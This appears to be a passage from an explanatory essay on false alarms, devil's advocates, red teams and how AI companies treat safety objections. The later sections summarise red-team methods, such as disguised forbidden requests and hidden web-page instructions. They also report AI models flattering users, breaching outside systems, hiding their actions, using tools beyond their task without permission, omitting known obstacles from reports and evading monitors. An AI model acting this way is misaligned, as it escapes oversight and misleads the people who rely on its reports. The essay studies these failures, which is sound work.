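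Forecasters have already acted on the fear of false alarms. Since 2012 the false-alarm ratio has fallen across the country, but so have the share of tornadoes that forecasters detect in advance and the time people get to prepare. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had started to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning, and that their skill hadn't changed. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and short notice affect casualties about equally, so a weather service probably can't save lives by reducing one at the expense of the other.

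*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adapts the usual model, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents, to account for how many people comply with warnings. If false alarms reduce compliance, it can make sense to warn less often than the stakes alone would justify. The same reasoning supports a safety team staying silent about small risks, but the strength of that argument depends on how much compliance the team would gain.

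### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) measured that gain in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. They had 354 students play a game in which they managed a company that salts icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. The game lasted 60 nights, 18 of them freezing.

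Most students got advice from a computer program that recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on their group. Some groups also saw the chance of freezing as a number. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the detailed results.

| Level at which the program recommends salt | Recommendations in 60 nights | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights caught | Compliance score (advice only) | Expected loss per night (advice only) | Expected loss per night (advice and probability) |
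|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 18 of 18 | 1.05 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 16 of 18 | 1.11 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 12 of 18 | 1.10 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 7 of 18 | 0.99 | $1,042 | $997 |

A compliance score of 1.11 means that students agreed with the advice roughly 11 percent more often than they would have with only a temperature forecast. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

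The program that recommended salt almost every night had hardly any influence. Students who used it lost $1,084 a night, the same as students with no advice. But warning less often than the stakes justified didn't help much either. When the level rose from 20 to 30 percent, the program missed four more freezing nights and students were no more likely to follow its advice. Adding a probability to the advice at the 20 percent level saved $59 a night, while the difference between the 10 and 20 percent levels was $34. In PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn describe false alarms as a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

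The students were wrong to discount the program that warned too often as much as they did. They lost $1,084 a night, but would have lost about $963 if they had always followed its advice. They were right to doubt the program that seldom warned. Always obeying it would have meant losing $1,138 a night, while students who had only its advice lost $1,042, because they sometimes salted when it told them not to.

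Across both versions of the advice, however, the students rated their trust in the forecasts highest when the program warned least often (2.76 on a six-point scale) and lowest when it warned most often (2.33). Executives might likewise say they respect the judgement of a safety team that objects only to the worst launches, even though its advice changes few of their decisions and misses most of the dangers.

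### The same advice with better or worse luck

In the salting game, the number of warnings and their quality changed together. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) separated the effect of past mistakes from the quality of the advice. In its main experiment, 240 students each played 100 rounds, choosing whether to pay for safety or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss changed every round and averaged 50 percent. Safety cost 75 tokens for half the students and 25 for the rest. The first group did best to take the risk unless they learned something alarming, and the second did best to pay unless they learned something reassuring.

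Different groups saw a recommendation, the chance of loss, both or neither. The recommendation was always the best choice on average, but it could turn out badly in any given round. The computer drew the outcomes separately for each student, so some students saw more mistakes than others even though their advice was equally good.

These mistakes made students less willing to follow advice that went against their usual choice. The researchers estimate that each mistake lowered the odds of following such advice by about 9 percent when students saw only a recommendation, and by about 5 percent when they also saw the probability. Students who saw only a recommendation followed this kind of advice 62 percent of the time when safety was expensive, and one more mistake would lower that to about 60 percent. Students who saw only the probability acted on it 88 percent of the time, and one more mistake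 would lower that by less than a percentage point.

A single false alarm has a small effect when quality is fixed, but the effect accumulates. Students also got better at following good advice as they played. In the group that saw only recommendations, about four rounds of practice made up for one mistake.

Bolton and Katok counted both needless warnings and false reassurances as mistakes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of false alarms. Mistakes made students less likely to follow advice only when it went against their usual choice, presumably because a student who ignored advice that agreed with that choice would have done the same thing anyway. A poor record should therefore weaken a safety team's objections much more than its clearances at a company that launches by default, and weaken its clearances more at a company that holds by default.

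It is hard to say how much of this was irrational. Bolton and Katok told the students that following the recommendations would earn them the most money on average. A student who fully believed this had no reason to care about a few unlucky rounds, but one who doubted it could sensibly treat each mistake as evidence, much as a new manager learns about a safety team from its record. The students who saw probabilities had less need to trust the recommendations, which may be why mistakes affected them less.

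In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok explained to some students exactly how the recommendation was calculated. This did little to make up for leaving out the probability, which suggests that doubt about the method was not the main problem.

Trusting a good adviser less after bad luck can lead to worse decisions. Li, Li and Liang (2023), in *Cry‐wolf syndrome in recommendation*, model a manufacturer that hires a forecaster to advise on how much capacity to build, and listens less after advice that turned out badly. If the forecaster's ability is fixed, this habit always lowers the manufacturer's performance. An AI company is in some ways more like this manufacturer than like a family in the path of a tornado, since it also pays for expert advice and then decides whether to follow it. But the result is theoretical and doesn't show how common the habit is among managers.

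### Overload and the trouble with counting overrides

Students in these games considered one warning at a time and had nothing else to do, while doctors are busier. Hospital software warns doctors when a drug order looks dangerous, for instance because two drugs interact, and they can usually override the warning.

Doctors who discount warnings sensibly and doctors who have stopped reading them can override the same share. In an invented example, two doctors each see 100 warnings, 5 of them serious, and override 90. The first reads the warnings and heeds all 5 serious ones, along with 5 others. The second is too busy to read them and overrides 90 at random, missing four or five of the serious ones. Someone has to examine the overridden warnings to tell the two doctors apart.

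A better test for overload is to remove trivial warnings and compare how many *serious* warnings doctors heed before and after. The share of all warnings heeded can be misleading. Suppose the hospital switches off 80 trivial warnings and leaves 20, including the same 5 serious ones. The careful doctor still heeds the same 10, so the share heeded rises from 10 to 50 percent although the doctor's behaviour hasn't changed. The busy doctor may now have time to read the remaining warnings and catch serious ones they would otherwise have missed.

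A company could make the same mistake with its safety team. If reviewers stop raising minor objections, managers will accept a larger share of the rest, and everyone may conclude that the team has regained its influence. But unless managers now accept serious objections they would previously have rejected, the share has risen only because the minor objections are no longer counted.

Managers also form opinions about the people who object, which doctors don't do with software. One employee might raise 20 concerns in a year and another 4, with half of each employee's concerns justified. The first has given the manager 10 useful warnings and the second only 2, but a manager who mostly remembers wasted meetings will prefer the second. Testing whether frequency itself does harm would require comparing employees like these, whose concerns are equally likely to be justified. If a larger share of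 the frequent objector's concerns are wrong, the manager's impatience may just be a reasonable response to less reliable warnings.

Executives at AI companies have few major launches to review, so they probably won't become numb to objections the way a doctor might to pop-up alerts. Overload seems more likely within a single review. A single objection may list 60 problems with a model, and an executive with an hour to read it may miss the two that matter.

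## Appointed dissenters and red teams

Managers can discount a safety team's objections because finding problems is the team's job. The extreme case is a *designated dissenter*, who is assigned to argue against a proposal whatever they believe. The more familiar name, *devil's advocate*, comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood. A devil's advocate, like a team that always objects, can inform listeners only through their arguments.

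### The same arguments, sincere or assigned

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested how listeners respond to such arguments in two experiments published in 2001. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions, discussed a lawsuit by computer, and had to agree on how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering, from almost nothing to more than $525,000. Nemeth chose a case in which people favour a low award, and every participant began below $150,000.

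Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three people, though the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of the three agreed with her, and in some groups the third argued for a high award. Some participants in those groups believed this was the person's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

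Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Nemeth concluded that this second group were convincing themselves they had been right.

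Listeners have good reason to take sincere dissent more seriously, because someone who has looked at the same case and reached a different conclusion gives them evidence that the case is less clear than it seemed, while a devil's advocate would have disagreed anyway. This justifies giving the advocate less weight, but it doesn't explain why people who had just read a good argument for the other side would spend their time defending their own.

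The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate does better if listeners know that she believes what she is arguing. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice of the experimenters played the advocate and typed the same scripted comments in every group. Some participants did not know the advocate's own opinion, some knew that she disagreed with her script, and some knew that she had believed it before the experimenter gave her the role. The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

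Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones, but dissent requested by the experimenter did not, even when people knew that the devil's advocate believed her arguments.

Nemeth suggests that playing a role shows no courage, and that people engage less with someone who cannot change her mind. Unrequested objections may also be more informative, because they show that the person thinks the matter is worth some unpleasantness. An invited critic doesn't show this, since she might have stayed silent without the invitation, and neither does a reviewer who has to comment on every launch.

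Unlike a devil's advocate, a safety reviewer can give clearance. If a safety team never does, managers may treat its objections like a devil's advocate's, even when the team sincerely holds them.

### Whether dissent improves the decision

Nemeth measured thoughts and proposed solutions, and neither shows whether people would have made a better choice. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues point out that a more creative solution is not necessarily a better one. They also doubt that reading a stranger's opinion is much like arguing with a colleague.

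Their own experiment used a kind of problem that groups usually get wrong. Suppose three reviewers all know the same two reassuring facts about a launch, and each also knows one warning sign that the others don't. If every fact counts equally, each reviewer sees two reasons to launch and one to hold. Together they have three reasons to hold and two to launch, but they will discover this only if they share their warning signs. In the experiment that began this line of research in 1985, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, and 18 percent did when the facts were divided this way.

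Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and their co-workers asked 135 groups of three to choose which of four job candidates to hire, with the relevant facts scattered among the members. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement found the best candidate significantly more often, even when no member had favoured that candidate at the start, and did better still when someone had. Disagreement helped mainly because it led to more intense discussion. It also made the discussion somewhat less biased towards facts that everyone already knew or that suited the speaker.

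A sincere objection can therefore improve a decision even when the objector is wrong. The table of losses for the 100 launches treated a needless hold only as a loss, but an objection that leads engineers to pool what they know could be useful even if the launch was safe. This benefit requires a real discussion, which an executive reading a memo alone won't have. It is also not completely reliable. In the 1985 experiment, groups set up to disagree did no better than the rest, perhaps because the method used to create disagreement worked poorly.

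*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with a devil's advocate. The experiment put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option and in others one person disagreed, and some groups of each type used a devil's advocate. The study measured whether groups sought out information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did, partly because it made people less confident. The experiment was fairly small, with 67 groups across four conditions, but its participants had experience of working in organisations.

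A devil's advocate may still add something when a group already disagrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The tendency weakened in groups that used a devil's advocate and whose members also started with different preferences. Perhaps the formal role made the group properly consider a doubt that someone already held.

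### When an assigned critic helps

Older research is much more favourable to devil's advocates. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from five decades and also found that the laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Case studies in organisations supported *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic must attack the original plan and present a rival one.

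These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, since a devil's advocate could easily be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* describes a literature that compares assigned critics with unchallenged expert advice. Much of the older research also measured the quality of decisions, while Nemeth measured how people thought.

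Nemeth kept the arguments identical so that only the speaker's role would vary. Outside her laboratory, a critic may find a mistake that nobody else has noticed, and the mistake is just as real if the critic was told to look for it. An appointed critic is therefore useful to the extent that they find something, and their disagreement alone should not persuade anyone. Assigned criticism also gives a meeting some structure, which may help in itself.

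A critic who has merely been assigned to object may not look very hard for problems. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that a devil's advocate often gives in too easily because they lose nothing if the majority refutes the unpopular argument. By contrast, the advocates for opposite sides in Dewatripont and Tirole's model search hard because their pay depends on winning.

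Assigned criticism can also be slow. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994), 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. Among people who tended to think about problems in simpler terms, the groups with a devil's advocate produced the worst recommendations.

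Companies often choose a devil's advocate because they want criticism without conflict. This is reasonable, since De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Companies can instead have the people who favour a decision write the case against it. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth describes Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing about why they are wrong. She considers this about as close as a group can get to sincere dissent when no one actually disagrees.

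### George Ball's place at the table

In experiments, the devil's advocate keeps the role for an hour or so. George Ball, the US undersecretary of state, held it for much longer. In 1961 he warned President Kennedy that sending troops to Vietnam would put 300,000 Americans there within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy, but about 385,000 were there by the end of 1966.

James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966, describes in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) how Ball's colleagues treated his doubts under President Lyndon Johnson. By his account, they encouraged Ball to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him to speak whenever they were considering another escalation. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for the right cause, the others felt that they had given the opposing case a full hearing, and the escalation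 continued.

Thomson calls this the "domestication of dissenters." Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing," and Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove." Everyone who heard these affectionate nicknames knew what the man would say before he said it.

Ball believed what he argued, so he was in much the same position as Nemeth's accomplice when the group knew that she agreed with her script. If Nemeth's result applies to a president's advisers, giving Ball the role made his sincere objections less effective. Greitemeyer's experiment suggests the opposite, since a formal role seemed to help when there was real disagreement behind it. Thomson's account can't settle the question, because nobody knows what Johnson would have done if Ball had objected without the title. Johnson may have understood the warnings and rejected them for other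 reasons. Thomson allows that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had stayed silent or left earlier.

The comfortable role also gave doubters a reason to stay. Thomson describes an "effectiveness trap," in which officials repeatedly gave way on one issue to keep their influence for later ones. Morris's honest adviser makes the same calculation when she hides a true warning to protect her reputation. In Washington, officials could easily keep postponing the objection that would justify their earlier silence.

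### How a standing role becomes a ritual

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that devil's advocacy solves some problems but creates others. Experts who agree with one another are usually right, so an office that has to challenge them every time will usually be wrong. People come to expect this and treat its challenges as a ritual, and the rare report that is right looks like all the others.

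Betts also repeats a story about a retired official who had supposedly worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers told him that war was coming, and he always denied it and was wrong only twice. Scoring forecasters by their share of correct answers would rank him far above a devil's advocate.

A single false alarm can damage an adviser's credibility even when the adviser has no official role as a dissenter. Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Betts reports that David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility after his warning in May proved wrong, and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Betts took this account from another scholar, Michael Handel, so it is second-hand.

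The 1973 war led American intelligence officials to consider appointing a devil's advocate of their own, as Marchio (2023) describes in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. His deputy, General Daniel Graham, tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974. He then suggested adding dissents, clearly labelled as artificial, to reports that had gone through unanimously year after year. Nemeth's experiments suggest that the label would have made these dissents ineffective.

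Colby's staff spent most of 1974 interviewing senior intelligence managers about the idea. Most opposed it. They argued that everyone would know the advocate was playing a part, which would push the advocate towards ever more extreme positions. One manager asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agency had no reason to believe. Some accepted that a special challenge made sense when a mistaken consensus would have very serious consequences. The managers had a stake in the matter, since the advocate would have challenged their own reports. Colby's staff noted that they generally preferred the versions least likely to have any real effect. The initiative produced no formal requirement or new office.

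### The Israeli review unit

After 1973, on the advice of an official inquiry, Israel created a small devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence service to challenge the prevailing view. In the weeks before 7 October 2023, the head of the unit warned that Hamas was likely to start a confrontation. On that day, Hamas fighters from Gaza attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people.

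The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the officer sent written assessments to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. Most Israeli leaders thought Hamas wanted quiet. He argued that progress towards an agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia and a recovery by the rival Palestinian Authority had given Hamas a reason to act soon. He made the same case in a speech on 26 September and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. The passages the newspaper quotes mention no date, place or method of attack.

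Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, conclude that no one appeared to heed the officer's warnings. Their evidence that he gave them comes from press reports of a letter he wrote in December, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had spoken up. However, he said his two written assessments had gone to many senior people, who could easily have contradicted him if they had not received them. It is much less clear what those people thought of the assessments at the time.

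Hanauer and Connell also show that the officer's role can't be the whole explanation, because warnings from people without that role were dismissed too. Border sentries reported that men with maps were examining the fence and digging holes beside it, and a commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking about it. A sergeant in the signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas was rehearsing an invasion plan that Israel had already obtained. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." These warnings were sincere and specific, but they contradicted a belief that almost everyone in charge held.

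An earlier alarm may have made matters worse. According to Israeli press reports, Hamas had planned to attack at Passover that year and called it off after noticing changes in the Israeli army's positions. Because no attack came, the army treated its warning as a mistake. If the reports are right, the warning was correct and had prevented the attack.

By 2023 the review unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Hanauer and Connell think this was far too few, but they doubt that even a much larger unit could have changed the leaders' minds. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of depending on lone contrarians. To know whether the unit's role had reduced its influence, one would need to compare its earlier warnings with equally good ones from elsewhere in the service.

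### When leaders listen to red teams

A *red team* is a group assigned to attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses. In *Red Team* (2015), the political scientist Micah Zenko drew on interviews with more than 200 people who had done or commissioned this work for armies, intelligence agencies and companies. The condition he puts first is that the boss must want a red team and show it, because otherwise everyone else will ignore the results or withhold cooperation. In Israel, no senior leader is known to have asked for a sceptical review of the intelligence on Gaza until the early hours of 7 October 2023.

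Zenko also found that red teams need to be independent enough to raise unwelcome points and to know the organisation well enough for their criticism to be useful. He recommends choosing people who are sceptical but tactful, and who keep changing their methods so that staff cannot predict what they will do. Leaders also have to be willing to act on bad news.

He advises using red teams only as often as necessary. If they come too often, they disrupt work and demoralise the people whose plans they attack, who may not have time to fix one set of problems before the next arrives. If they come too seldom, the organisation becomes complacent again. This advice comes from practitioners, who may overrate their own methods, and it doesn't specify a frequency. It also suits occasional exercises better than safety reviews, since a company can't responsibly skip reviewing a dangerous model just because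 it reviewed the last one. It can, however, save its most disruptive tests for the launches where they are most likely to find something.

### Arguing and demonstrating

Some red teams argue for a conclusion, while others demonstrate it. The Israeli unit argued that Hamas's intentions had changed, so its readers had to decide how far to trust its judgement. A team that gets a fake bomb past airport security has shown that a bomb could get through, whether or not the team is sincere or was ordered to look for weaknesses.

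An organisation can often partly test a claim instead of only arguing about it. Hanauer and Connell point out that Israel already had Hamas's invasion plan and could have wargamed it. Senior officers who thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities would then have had to show where it failed.

Published evaluations of AI models contain many demonstrations. Testers disguise a forbidden request until the model answers it, hide instructions in a web page to see whether the model follows them, or give the model hacking tools and let it attack a simulated company network. When a tester finds a prompt that produces usable instructions for making a poison, a sceptical manager can enter the same prompt, and an independent chemist can check the answer. As in the theory of checkable evidence, the result carries the same weight whoever found it, so a team that has objected to the last 20 launches can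 still prove its point about this one.

Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so one successful attack may not mean much. A tester who shows a manager only the one attempt in 50 that worked gives a true but incomplete account. The manager can discover the omission by running the attack many more times. A low success rate may still be serious. If an attack works once in 50 tries, someone who can make 200 attempts has about a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

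A working attack proves that a weakness exists, but managers still have to judge whether the weakness makes the launch dangerous. Suppose a red team can break all 5 dangerous models in the 100-launch example and 76 of the 95 safe ones. A successful attack then raises the probability of danger only from 5 to 6 percent. Signal dilution can therefore affect red teams even when their attacks work. The difficulty of the attack may be more informative. If a beginner can break 4 of the dangerous models within an hour, but only 6 of the safe ones, a model that fails this test has a 40 percent chance of being dangerous.

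Managers can also argue that a test was unrealistic because the simulated network had no defenders, or because the testers had switched off safeguards that customers will have. These objections are reasonable and can often be resolved with further tests. But demonstrations don't force anyone to act. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration had a red team that smuggled fake weapons and bombs through airport checkpoints. Bogdan Dzakovic, who led some of its operations, told the commission on the September 2001 attacks that the team had succeeded up to 90 percent of the time and that the agency had done little about it.

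A red team's reputation matters much more when it finds nothing than when it finds a weakness. The manager can rerun a successful attack without knowing who devised it, but can't learn much from a failed search without knowing how good the team is and how long it tried. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a serious weakness. If a team that finds nine in ten such weaknesses finds none, the probability falls to 9 percent. If the team finds only two in ten, the probability falls only to 44 percent.

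Some dangers are also too serious to demonstrate in full. Testers can watch a model help a beginner through a laboratory procedure with harmless materials, but they can't release a real pathogen to measure the harm. They have to infer the rest from what they could test, and a manager's trust in that inference will depend on how sound their earlier arguments were.

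## What has happened to safety objections at AI companies

Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI released one model despite its testers' unease, delayed another until it had stronger safeguards, and shelved a third. It then released a fourth that was less open about its own work than an earlier model. The company's explanations of these decisions show what its staff found and roughly what a delay would have meant, but why managers listened in some cases and not in others is much less clear.

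### Vague unease about GPT-4o

Expert testers tried out the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in what OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks", and some found it slightly off. OpenAI later explained that some testers were mainly worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone asked for a delay, so the testers' remarks may not strictly have been objections. But managers considered withholding the update because of the remarks, and decided that good test scores and happy trial users outweighed them.

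The trial results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it now thinks this helped make the model sycophantic. The trial also counted these clicks, so it partly measured how well the training had worked, and a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 6 of those and 9 of the 90 sound updates. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 40 percent chance of being faulty. If 90 percent of sound updates but only 30 percent of faulty ones do well in a user trial, a good result lowers that chance to about 18 percent. But if users enjoy the fault, faulty updates do just as well in the trial as sound ones, and the chance should stay at 40 percent.

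The testers' unease would be much weaker evidence of a problem if they often felt it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't said how many of the others felt off to someone. One bad outcome shows that the testers noticed a real problem this time, but it doesn't show that managers were wrong to doubt such remarks in general.

OpenAI would probably have lost little by waiting, since it expected the update to be fairly subtle. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. They changed its instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The launch review had not included a specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company added a sycophancy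 test and promised to block future launches based on testers' impressions, even when the user trials look good.

### A dangerous ability in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the model whose hacking ability OpenAI had warned about in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had reached the highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical". Astra was the first model to receive this rating. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

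Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. The staff worried that it might have seen those flaws in training, so they built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gave an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

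A Critical rating allows a launch only after safeguards are strengthened, so it works like a conditional objection. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them. At launch it planned to restrict the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The company evidently accepted some inconvenience for safety, although it gave no estimate of lost revenue. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout, so an outsider can't tell whether reviewers had to press for the delay or managers wanted it from the start.

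Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested in August that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training, along with other work, for two weeks after a separate incident that summer. OpenAI agents, not including Astra, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI improved isolation and monitoring during the pause. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

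The pause therefore isn't good evidence that managers heed warnings, because they don't need to trust an adviser to believe that a break-in has already happened. It would be more useful to know whether anyone had objected to the conditions of the hacking test beforehand, but OpenAI's account of Astra doesn't cover this.

To approve the release, managers had to believe two kinds of reassuring test results. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. Staff also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did.

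Transformer, a publication that covers AI, pointed out that Astra was remarkably good at recognising when someone was testing it, so it might behave well only during tests. If so, its good results are weak evidence that it is safe, just as they would be if a weak red team had found no problems. A bad result would still have been convincing evidence of a problem.

Astra was also harder to monitor than earlier models through its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI released the model anyway, writing in its safety overview that it took this trend seriously and was still investigating. Publishing a concern at launch is a reasonable middle course between ignoring it and holding the model, but it means that OpenAI did not make resolving the concern a condition of release.

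### Failed tests and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra with an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company's researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model tried to hide what it had and hadn't done. It also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission.

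*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points. Both matter most in a model meant to work for long periods without supervision, as this one was. If it acts without permission, an accurate report at least lets the user discover the damage and perhaps undo it.

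OpenAI gave up something by stopping. The model was meant for ChatGPT and for Codex, its programming assistant, and Gangwar thought OpenAI could have announced it at a developer conference the next day. But GPT-6 Astra had come out on 3 September, and two smaller models in the same family had followed a week before the cancellation. Customers already had a new and very capable product, so the hold hurt OpenAI much less than it would have hurt a company with nothing else to sell.

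Holding back the model might also have helped OpenAI. Stanciuc notes that one of the company's agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June and that others breached Hugging Face in July. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. Releasing a less obedient model that month would have looked very bad. Safety staff may therefore have met unusually little resistance, which makes the decision weaker evidence of their influence than it would have been a year earlier.

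The tests did find specific faults, so the objection wasn't necessarily just a convenient excuse. But neither Gangwar nor Stanciuc identifies who made the final decision or reports whether anyone argued for a release. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said outsiders needed a way to determine how companies make such decisions. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London approved of withholding the model but added that the information released so far didn't show how likely it was to cause harm.

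Less than two months later, OpenAI faced a related fault in its two November models, and it released both. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through their safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what people intend, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. The larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some experiments.

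This could be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on both permission and reporting, and its failures may have been more serious. Leaving out an obstacle is also different from giving a false account of what one did, although either could mislead a user. But managers may also have been unwilling to accept a second cancelled launch in a row. Both models' scores on the same tests would help to decide between these explanations, especially if managers had set the passing score before they saw the results.

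### Why managers might overrule an objection

People who believe that a safety team has lost influence by objecting too often usually point to an objection that managers ignored. Managers may have ignored it because the team objected so often, but they might also have found the evidence weak or cared too much about revenue, or the person objecting might have had no power to delay the launch.

OpenAI essentially attributes its GPT-4o decision to weak evidence, since it had only testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. Lack of authority could also explain the decision, because the company's usual procedure did not yet allow problems with a model's personality to block a launch. Commercial interest may have contributed, as the deciding argument was that users liked the update. Dilution is possible, but only if testers had made similar remarks about other models, and OpenAI's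 account contains no sign of this.

By the time of GPT-6.1 Astra, the evidence came from specific tests, the company had formally agreed to let dishonesty block a launch, and recent accidents had made a bad release more embarrassing. Any of these changes could explain why managers listened.

The influence of commercial interest is particularly hard to identify. A sensible decision-maker should be less willing to delay a launch when delay is more expensive, so managers who overrule more objections before a big product announcement aren't necessarily biased. Better evidence of bias would be uneven scrutiny, where managers order another test whenever a result is bad but accept every good result at once. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 80 percent of the time. If managers allow a second, independent attempt after each failure and accept a pass on either, the model will fail both only 64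 percent of the time, so the share of dangerous models that pass rises from 20 to 36 percent.

Dates and procedures often reveal a lack of authority. An objection may fail even if everyone believes it, because it arrives after the chief executive has announced the launch or goes to a product manager who can't change the schedule. If the same reviewers succeed whenever a launch needs their signature and fail otherwise, managers' opinion of them is probably not the main problem.

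### The record that would settle it

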